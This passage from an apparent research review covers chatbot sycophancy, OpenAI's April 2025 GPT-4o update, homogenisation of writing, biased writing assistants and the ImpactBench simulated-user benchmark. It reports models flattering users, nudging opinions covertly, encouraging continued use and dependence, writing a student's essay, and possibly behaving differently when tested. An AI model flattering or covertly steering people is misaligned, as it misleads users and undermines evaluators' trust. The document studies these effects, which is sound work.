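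The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of its arguments supported the person's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite. People seem to have learned useful information despite the slant, and their accuracy on questions with a correct answer improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

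When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more supportive, 77% of its arguments favoured the person's leaning. The convergence fell to a statistically insignificant 0.03 standard deviations, but people did not move further apart than they would have without a chatbot. So flattery at these levels pushed people towards their initial view only enough to cancel out the effect of the chatbot's useful information. A three-minute chat about a tax bill is very different from a quarrel with a partner, where people may have more of their self-image at stake and no correct answer to discover.

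The two studies' results also seem to conflict on how much flattery people want. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles under the names Model A, B and C, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, rated the extra-supportive chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one. Perhaps people like some flattery, and ordinary models already provide about as much as they want.

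### Do more capable models flatter less?

Models do not appear to flatter less as they improve, so capability rank is little help in predicting this kind of influence. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Astra. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The share of supporting arguments has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year since 2024, which is not statistically significant. Setting three of the models to reason for longer changed their shares by only a few points, in no consistent direction.

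Release date is only a rough proxy for capability, and the researchers tested single replies through the API, where sycophancy can differ from the app. They also counted replies with no arguments either way as balanced. These made up 27% of cases and could have hidden a small trend. Still, models improved greatly over that period, so a strong link between capability and this kind of flattery would probably have shown up. The earlier audit of seven systems, in which those with more knowledge tended to flatter less, is much weaker evidence.

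Capability could still change the effect of flattery. A more knowledgeable model may include more useful facts in an equally supportive reply. Conlon and Schwardmann found some sign of this. GPT-5.2 brought people's choices somewhat closer together than the older GPT-4o did, but the difference was not always significant.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which neither capability tests nor user ratings prevented the release of a sycophantic model. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

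The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing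 that risk for some time, but its release checks didn't include a test for it.

OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers over the testers' impressions. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help judge it, a weakness in the user trial that more participants would not have fixed. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training will produce more flattery, which will look like an improvement in the trial. OpenAI said in its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces on the company's forum, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

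OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release. The case shows how user approval can mislead a developer. It does not show how much the flattery influenced users, because OpenAI did not publish the trial ratings or measure the update's effects on people.

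### What ratings can forecast

Ratings do capture immediate appeal, which can affect adoption. People who got flattering advice from Cheng and colleagues' chatbots rated it more highly and were keener to come back. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found GPT-5.2 more useful than GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to choose it for another conversation. In the accounting formula, ratings could therefore help estimate how many people a model reaches and how often they use it, although price and defaults matter too.

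User ratings are a poorer guide to the effect of each conversation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, making the chatbot more supportive lowered its usefulness rating by only 0.07 points but removed most of its effect on people's choices. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 changed the rating by 0.18 points, with no reliable change in the effect on choices.

One reason may be that what people enjoy in a conversation differs from what changes their minds. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed them because they felt validated. Participants also thought these chatbots were unbiased. However, Conlon and Schwardmann note that ordinary models had no effect on attitudes in that study.

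Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning would change how people rated a flattering chatbot. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the chatbot, some of them under a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and the wish to return by 0.15, but it did not significantly change how right people felt or whether they meant to make amends. The title overstates the contrast a little, because the estimated effect on how right people felt (0.08 standard deviations) was only slightly smaller than the significant effect on how objective the chatbot seemed (0.11).

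Users can't mark a model down for errors they don't notice. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of a popular chatbot. The chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but brought them no closer to the answer. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' mistaken beliefs than a more sycophantic one.

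Better questions would help with some of this. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had people rate chatbots on uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement, which users aren't asked about when they vote for A or B. The raters easily told the highly sycophantic chatbots from the others (a difference of 2.32 standard deviations).

Timing is harder to fix, because people vote at the end of a conversation, and a friendly model's appeal can fade within four weeks. A vote also doesn't measure how much someone cares. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard on which GPT-5 Chat ranked first on 20 September 2025, six weeks after the protests over GPT-4o began. It could have ranked first because most voters mildly preferred it, even while a few people grieved for GPT-4o.

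User ratings also leave out the other people affected by a chatbot's advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read that they were in the wrong, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whom the AI had supported. The recipients might well have preferred the chatbot that users liked less.

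## Effects on language and culture

In the flattery experiments, a chatbot's advice affected the other person in the dispute as well as the user. Writing assistance also affects people other than the user, but on a much larger scale, because a model that drafts emails, essays and job applications affects everyone who reads them. Many people use the same few models, so small habits in a model's writing can also change how a whole population writes.

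### Why a score for one answer can't show variety

Benchmarks score answers one at a time, so they don't measure homogenisation, the loss of variety across a collection of texts. A model that gave every user the same excellent opening line would get full marks each time.

One common measure of variety is entropy:

***H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ**

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of writers who choose option *i*, and the result is in bits. Suppose people writing cover letters choose evenly among ten openings. The entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. An assistant then leads 70% of them to one opening, while the rest split evenly among the other nine, with a thirtieth of all writers choosing each. The entropy falls to

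**0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂ 30 = 0.36 + 1.47 = 1.83 bits**

An entropy of 1.83 bits is as much variety as 3.6 equally popular openings would give (2^1.83). The chance that two randomly chosen letters open the same way rises from 10% to 50%. Yet raters who see one letter at a time might prefer every assisted letter to what its writer would have written alone. Only someone who reads many of the letters, such as an employer, would notice the loss of variety.

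The result also depends on whether different models favour the same answers. Suppose half the writers use one assistant and half use another, and each assistant leads 70% of its users to a favourite opening. The entropy is 2.37 bits if the two favourites differ, but 1.83 bits if they are the same, as though everyone had used one assistant. Testing either assistant alone would not show which case applies. The second may be closer to the truth, since *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites evidence that different model families respond very similarly to open-ended prompts. In its own data, all three model families produced less varied answers than any group of people.

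### Everyday writing is common in use and rare in tests

In four earlier analyses of what people ask language models to do, writing, brainstorming and similar tasks made up 28% to 62% of use. *Societal Impacts Research Requires Benchmarks for Creative Composition Tasks* (Shen and Guestrin, 2025) examines what these broad categories contain, using two public collections of about a million conversations each, from 2023 and 2024. Shen and Guestrin removed duplicates, very short prompts and non-English prompts, then sorted the rest into 100 clusters by topic. They kept the 43 clusters in which at least 30% of prompts contained words associated with creative work, and read 100 prompts from each.

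The themes Shen and Guestrin found ranged from fan fiction and song lyrics to condolence messages, cover letters and sports forecasts. Existing tests of creative writing mostly covered fiction, often at a professional level. They found few or no tests for emails, job applications, business ideas and product names, where similar answers could matter a good deal. For example, if thousands of people ask for a cosmetic brand name and all receive the same good one, it is of little use to them collectively.

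The researchers started with 2 million prompts but closely read only about 4,300. Their analysis is better evidence of the range of tasks than of how common each one is. One user's fan-fiction prompts outnumbered all the prompts in the dataset that mentioned résumés. Shen and Guestrin give this as a reason not to rely on Arena's votes for these tasks, because heavy users with niche interests could decide the ranking.

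Adding cover letters to an ordinary benchmark would not solve the problem either, because standard scoring compares each answer with a reference, and an answer close to the reference is by definition not new. Shen and Guestrin propose judging novelty by comparing a batch of answers to the same prompt, including answers from different models. Developers have started to address the problem with newer tests. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* describes one, CreativityPrism, that covers creative writing and divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas.

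### Wording that spreads from models to people

The best-documented effect of language models on culture is a change in how often certain words appear. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) took 10,000 scientific abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each one and write a new abstract from the summary. It then looked for words that were far more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals, and whose use in scientific papers had jumped by 2024 without an obvious cause. "Delve" became the most famous example.

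New words often enter science because scientists have something new to discuss. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) found that the words that suddenly became common in biomedical abstracts during the Covid pandemic were almost all content words, such as "respiratory". The words that did so in 2024 were almost all style words, which a new discovery or disease would not explain.

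Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, checked whether the pattern extends beyond abstracts. They analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and tracked 14,484 common English words, counting different forms of a word together. After 2022, 796 words surged, including "underscore" and "establish", 199 declined, including plain words such as "good" and "happen", and 71 rose and then fell. In total, about 7% of the tracked words changed. The changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics. Bekkerman and colleagues call the affected vocabulary negligible, but they compare it with the tens of millions of distinct words in the papers, most of which must be names, symbols and rare technical terms.

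These papers can't show whether anyone's own vocabulary changed, because an author may have pasted in a model-written sentence. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) therefore recommends looking at unscripted speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, did this with 824,634 podcast episodes, using software to screen out scripted ones. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a mixture of words it doesn't favour, weighted to match the favoured word's popularity before ChatGPT came out. The table shows how the share of episodes containing "delve" differed from that comparison.

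| Type of podcast | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all types | +9% | −35% |
| Sport | −7% | – |

The rise in science and technology is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.01), but the one in education is less certain (*p* = 0.06), and the first figures for the general sample and sport are small. Other words rose as well as "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and 8 became less common. Some of the 28, such as "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates, they found no such rise.

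The podcasts don't show whether speakers picked up the words from a chatbot, from papers or from each other. In a separate experiment, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly stuck to one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". People then described the pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word 17%. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and the figures were 58% and 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

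The experiment shows that a short conversation can change which words people use, at least for a few minutes. This takes little ability, since a far weaker model could also have used the word "mug".

### Opinions shifted by a writing assistant

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued with people, but a writing assistant can affect what people think without arguing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others got suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. Whenever a writer paused, the assistant offered a continuation that the writer could accept word by word or ignore.

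People who used the assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its position on social media, whether that position was favourable or critical. Laziness explains only part of this, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task were clearly affected.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Most people did not notice the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

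The study asked people about their original opinion only at the end, when the assistant might already have changed how they remembered it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed it up with *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. Those given suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. This included the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less, so the arguments alone don't account for the effect.

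The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased GPT-4 assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

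Why this works is still unclear. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or adjust them to match it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that people writing with an assistant spend less time recalling their own ideas and more time judging and extending the ones it suggests. That would fit the original study, where the assistant's slant appeared from the first sentence instead of growing as its arguments accumulated.

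All these assistants were biased on purpose. An ordinary one might have a weaker slant, or different slants on different topics. Neither study followed people long enough to find out whether the effect lasts.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines how text from ordinary models affects readers. In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs on political issues. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, their list of reasons or just a number showing how much they agreed. Writers could edit the model's version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

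Readers, who were not told about the AI, thought the assisted writers held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and were more confident (by 7.8 points). In a later experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-written paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.41 points more than human-written ones. The advantage was 2.87 points where the AI had most changed the impression a writer gave, but there was no reliable advantage where it had changed that impression little. So a model can influence people who have never used it, through users who think the text fairly states their own views.

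Writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme. The researchers cut the exaggeration by about half by selecting AI paragraphs that stayed closer to the writer's position, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. A developer relying on user ratings would have kept the version that exaggerated more.

### Better stories that are more alike

A 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser is the best-known evidence that AI help can improve individual texts while reducing variety. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that access to a model's ideas made people's stories in that experiment better but more similar. The same review reports that Padmakumar and He found less variety among argumentative essays when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions. It also reports that Anderson and colleagues found that people who used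 a language model to come up with ideas became more alike as a group, though each felt more productive.

In Röttger and colleagues' data, assistance made the biggest difference to writers who came across as least confident. Those at the 10th percentile gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those at the 90th gained only 2.6. The standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points. Readers' impressions became more uniform on 22 of the 29 qualities the researchers measured. A teacher or employer might welcome some of this, since it is partly the result of weak writers catching up.

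The benefit is harder to see when a model draws writers towards someone else's culture. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment in which 118 Indians and Americans wrote about topics chosen to bring out cultural practices and values, with or without inline suggestions. The suggestions shifted the Indians' writing towards Western styles. They also saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians, presumably because the model's first guess was more often what an American wanted to say. An experiment with only 118 people from two countries can't show how general this is, but the result fits the argument in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) that language models reinforce dominant styles at the expense of others.

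In most of this research, a person is in charge and the model makes suggestions. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that models now often do most of the work, with a person stepping in at one stage. The results may not apply to that arrangement.

### Other explanations for the changes

Experiments with random assignment can rule out changes in fashion as an explanation, but they cover only hours or days. Studies of published writing cover years, but much else has changed in that time.

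Some trends began long before ChatGPT. Bekkerman and colleagues found that computer science papers have become steadily more alike in topic since 2015, as the field converged on deep learning. This trend has slowed slightly since 2021. Anyone who compared only 2015 and 2025 could wrongly blame language models for the growing similarity.

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, allowed for existing trends in 638,937 abstracts of preprints, papers that researchers post online themselves. For each feature of the writing, they fitted

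***y* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*I* + β₃*T* + error**

where *y* is the feature's average in month *t*, *I* is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards, and *T* counts the months since the release. The existing trend is β₁, and β₃ is how much it changed. Words got longer faster than before. A standard formula for the years of schooling a reader needs rose by an extra 0.54 years annually in artificial intelligence papers and an extra 0.17 in medical ones. Sentences also became less deeply nested and more uniform in how nested they were.

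Hubarava and Ineichen don't attribute these changes to language models, and their method can't rule out another cause that began at about the same time. For example, Bekkerman and colleagues found that the growth of computer science teams in Asia accelerated, and a change in who writes papers could affect their style.

Publishers also affect the results. In health and life sciences, papers seemed to become more alike in topic much faster after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues traced much of this to standard passages on licensing, data and authors' roles. Once they filtered out 105 stock terms, the trend was much closer to flat. This explanation fits preprints much less well, since researchers usually post them without a publisher's formatting.

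People learn to recognize marker words, which suggest that a model wrote a text. The use of "delve" fell in both papers and podcasts after it became a joke about ChatGPT. OpenAI's newer models also use it less, which may explain some of the decline. A drop in the use of a marker word doesn't show that a model's influence has ended, because an author can delete "delve" and keep the rest of the sentence. In Hubarava and Ineichen's data, the use of some marker words rose and then fell while the changes in sentence structure continued.

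The evidence that science as a whole has lost variety is weak. Bekkerman and colleagues found no significant change in 2022 in the variety of vocabulary within papers in any of their five fields. This doesn't contradict the experiments on stories and essays, because papers could become more like one another while each still used as many different words as before. But the study's measure of similarity between papers also hardly changed, apart from the trends in computer science and biomedicine.

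### Do more capable models reduce variety more?

None of the human experiments described here varied a model's capability while keeping its post-training the same. Williams-Ceci and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their two experiments on biased assistants, but the topics and designs also differed, so the results don't show which model had more effect. Jakesch and colleagues found that GPT-3, which is very weak by current standards, was capable enough to shift opinions.

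Röttger and colleagues compared three models but did not choose them to differ in capability. Claude changed readers' impressions by an average of 8.8 points across 20 qualities measured on a 100-point scale, DeepSeek by 8.7 and ChatGPT by 8.6. How people used the models mattered far more, with an average change of 10.5 points when a model was given only the writer's level of agreement and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph.

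Researchers have compared large and small models more directly by asking each the same question many times, without any human writers, but the results conflict. In *NoveltyBench* (2025), leading models such as GPT-4o gave an average of fewer than three distinct answers in ten attempts, and the most varied models were among the smallest. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) also found that larger models generated less diverse information. But *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that larger models generally produced more variety in meaning and slightly less in wording.

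Part of the disagreement may come from how the tests score bad answers. A small model can produce many different answers because some of them are poor. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that uniqueness fell and quality rose as models got larger, and that medium-sized models did best overall on one set of open-ended questions. A test that gives credit only for good answers will favour larger models more than a test that counts every distinct answer.

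Even a clear result would not settle what happens to human writing, because people ask different questions, reject some suggestions and edit others. A more capable model might reduce variety more because people accept more of what it writes, or less because it is better at picking up each writer's style. Guessing a model's influence from its capability rank can also mislead. GPT-5, for example, is more capable than the early GPT models but uses "delve" far less, so it would do less to spread the word.

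No one has yet tested whether a model's benchmark rank predicts how much it homogenises writing, and the number of people using each model may well matter more than any difference between the models. Comparing two models' effects on variety would take more participants than most experiments, because variety can only be measured across a group. A thousand people writing with the same model on the same topic provide only one measurement, and researchers would need many such groups to tell two models apart.

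## Testing social behaviour with simulated users

Before releasing a model, a developer can test how it behaves towards people, such as whether it flatters them, claims to have feelings or urges them to keep talking. The developer can't wait the years it would take to find out whether the model changes how people write or whom they confide in. Developers publish few results from such tests, and the rules that mention persuasion or emotional dependence mostly don't specify how to measure them.

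### What developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that accompanied model releases and 183 later sources on how they reported evaluations of bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost and the labour of people who label and moderate data. Scores ranged from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' own reporting averaged 0.72, while independent evaluations averaged 2.62. Among the large companies, Meta averaged 1.18, Google 1.17, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51.

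The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. A release report scored 0 on any topic it left out, whereas most independent studies were in the sample because a search had found that they evaluated the topic. But developers' scores were low even without the comparison, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had become less detailed over time. One developer told the researchers that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

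The seven topics did not include persuasion or emotional dependence. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, because these depend on how a model is used. Their figures therefore cover impacts that are easier to assess, and developers report little even about those.

Baack and colleagues found that none of the 231 benchmarks developers highlighted in release announcements in 2025 addressed bias, harm or safety. The study excluded model cards, the longer technical documents where companies usually put safety results, so the finding covers what companies advertise rather than everything they test. The advertised results are also hard to compare, since 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements.

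### Company frameworks, the EU code and China's rules

The leading developers also publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they will watch for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion when it was released in December 2023, but OpenAI removed persuasion in the April 2025 revision. It said it would handle the risk through other means, including limits on using its tools for political campaigning. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

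Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no such threshold in its 2025 versions, which focused on weapons and automated AI research. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic does tell the model not to manipulate people or encourage reliance they would not endorse on reflection, but someone still has to test whether the model meets that standard.

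The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A lonely user's attachment to a chatbot doesn't fit that description well, and a companion app built on a weaker model could fall outside these commitments.

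China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, directly address attachment. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a human personality for continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, work assistants or educational tools. Providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or use emotional manipulation to push people into harmful decisions. They may not offer minors virtual partners or family members. If someone shows signs of dependence, the service must remind them that they are talking to an AI and display a notice after every two hours of continuous use. Providers must also let people leave promptly, which would rule out the manipulative goodbyes an earlier audit found on five companion platforms.

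A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The second trigger depends on reach, the first term in the accounting formula, not on capability. The assessment must cover matters such as the number of users, how long they use the service and how it handles emotional crises. But time spent is a poor measure of attachment, and the requirements listed by Latham & Watkins don't include a test of whether the service makes people dependent.

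Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that the rules target emotional dependency itself, regardless of what a chatbot says. A company may find such dependency hard to disprove. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both withdrew their companion features on the day the rules took effect. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, though only some used companions. One student, who had at times talked to her Doubao character for more than five hours a day, said the withdrawal had in effect ended their relationship.

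### From an expert's concern to a pass rate

A company that wanted to keep such a feature would need a way to show how its model treats people. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues released one in October 2026, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They tested ten models in conversations with simulated users. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* traces the project to a workshop of 80 experts a year earlier.

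The process starts with a concern, for example that chatbots make decisions for people who would benefit from making their own. The concerns came from an open call to experts and from existing benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 turned them into draft metrics, which researchers then corrected. Each metric describes one behaviour that a reader could spot in a transcript. A metric might measure whether the model invites users to weigh a choice against their own priorities. A model passes by showing a desirable behaviour like this one, or by avoiding a harmful one, such as undermining a user's friendships.

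Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then wrote three situations for each metric, and the researchers adapted each one for a teenager and an adult. In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the model to choose. The scenario specifies the learner's circumstances, a hidden aim of getting the model to fail, and moves to make at particular turns, such as stressing on the third turn that the enrolment deadline is close.

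Claude Sonnet 5 played the user. Before each message it planned how to reach the next move, and software added typing errors to make the text look more natural. Conversations lasted up to six turns. GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge model, then read the transcript and decided whether the behaviour had occurred. In the course example, the tested model had to invite the learner to think about the choice, so just writing a comparison of the two courses would not be enough. The judge was not told whether a behaviour was desirable or harmful, and software converted its answer into a pass or a fail.

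Each model had 4,854 conversations, one for each combination of 809 metrics, three situations and two age groups, for a total of 48,540 across all models. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant conversations (95% interval 66.2% to 71.0%) and avoided harmful ones in 53.1% (50.4% to 55.6%).

| Model | Showed desirable behaviour | Avoided harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% |
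| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 38.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% |

The models differed much more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for harmful behaviours and 15.9 for desirable ones. In conversations about social relationships, the rate of avoiding harm ranged from 17.3% to 83.3%.

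The models almost always encouraged the user to come back or keep talking, avoiding this in only 1.7% of the conversations that tested for it. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. In one case, a simulated student under pressure asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but eventually wrote the whole essay and described it as "ready to paste in".

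### How the ranking compares with capability

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call capability a poor proxy for human impact, but they cite earlier research rather than testing the claim. The table allows only a rough check because it has no matching capability scores for the ten models. The last four models are open, and open models generally score lower than the best commercial ones on capability benchmarks. All six commercial models showed desirable behaviour more often than any of the four open ones, and five of the six were also better at avoiding harm. One possible reason is that more capable models are better at identifying what a user needs. Another is that the companies with the strongest models also do more post-training on how to treat users.

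Among similar models, the higher-ranked one may not do better. Claude Opus 5 sits above Claude Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's range, but Sonnet did better on both measures. Its 1.5-point lead on desirable behaviour may be noise, but its 3.8-point lead on avoiding harm is probably too large to be. The persuasion results were similar, in that large differences in scale mattered but small ones among leading models were a poor guide to persuasiveness.

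A model's overall rank can also differ widely from its rank in particular areas. GLM-5.2 came ninth for desirable behaviour overall but first for supporting creative work, at 90.6%. Models that ranked higher on financial metrics tended to rank lower on everything else (a rank correlation of −0.57). The overall order depends partly on the weight given to each of the 26 source benchmarks, which contain between 6 and 149 metrics each. If each benchmark counts equally, GPT-5.6 Luna falls from second to fourth at avoiding harm.

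Comparisons on a single topic are based on few conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 avoided behaviours that encourage emotional dependence more often than any other model tested, passing 43 times out of 72 (60%). The margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and would be larger if conversations on the same metric tend to have similar results.

### Can a judge model recognise harm?

GPT-5.6 Luna judged its own conversations and those of its rivals, and Claude Sonnet 5 played the user opposite itself. Judge models may favour text like their own, so it matters whether people reach the same verdicts. A panel of 19 outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the metrics, and the majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

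**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Here κ was 0.667, which implies that guessing would have produced agreement about half the time.

Errors at this rate would blur the differences between models. If the judge is wrong with probability *e*, whether or not the behaviour occurred, then

**observed rate = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × true rate**

With *e* at about one in six, a true gap of 15 points between two models would appear as a gap of 10. The order would stay the same as long as the judge made the same errors with every model. But the order could change if the judge favoured models from its own family, and GPT-5.6 models took the top two places.

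This calculation treats the experts' majority verdict as the truth, but the experts often disagreed. On four metrics that several of them reviewed, pairs of experts agreed between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time. They agreed least on whether a model had helped someone learn step by step. They judged the example conversations an adequate test of the metric in only 20 of 33 assessments, and were unsure in ten. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to recheck the set of metrics on intrusive help with planning, because every model failed every test of harmful behaviour in it.

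### Behaviour is only half of influence

MIT Media Lab warns that the scores "are not direct measures of downstream effects on users". A model that passes a test of supporting independence has not made anyone more independent. The distinction is between propensity, which is how often a model shows a behaviour, and efficacy, which is how far the behaviour changes people. Roughly,

**effect of a conversation = sum over behaviours of (propensity × efficacy)**

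ImpactBench estimates propensity for 809 behaviours but does not estimate their efficacy. A common behaviour may affect people less than a rare one, and increasing a behaviour may even reduce its effect. In the month-long Llama trial, people grew less attached to the friendliest version than to a moderately friendly one, so a test that counted friendly behaviours would have ranked those two versions in the wrong order for attachment.

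The scores also can't be used to estimate how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use, and they probably overstate it. The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, and reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 70.9% of sampled conversations. Conversations of six turns are too short to show what happens over weeks of daily use.

The researchers also could not rule out that the models recognised they were being tested and behaved differently as a result. The tests ran through the API, where an earlier audit found less sycophancy on average than in the companies' apps.

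### What narrower tests add

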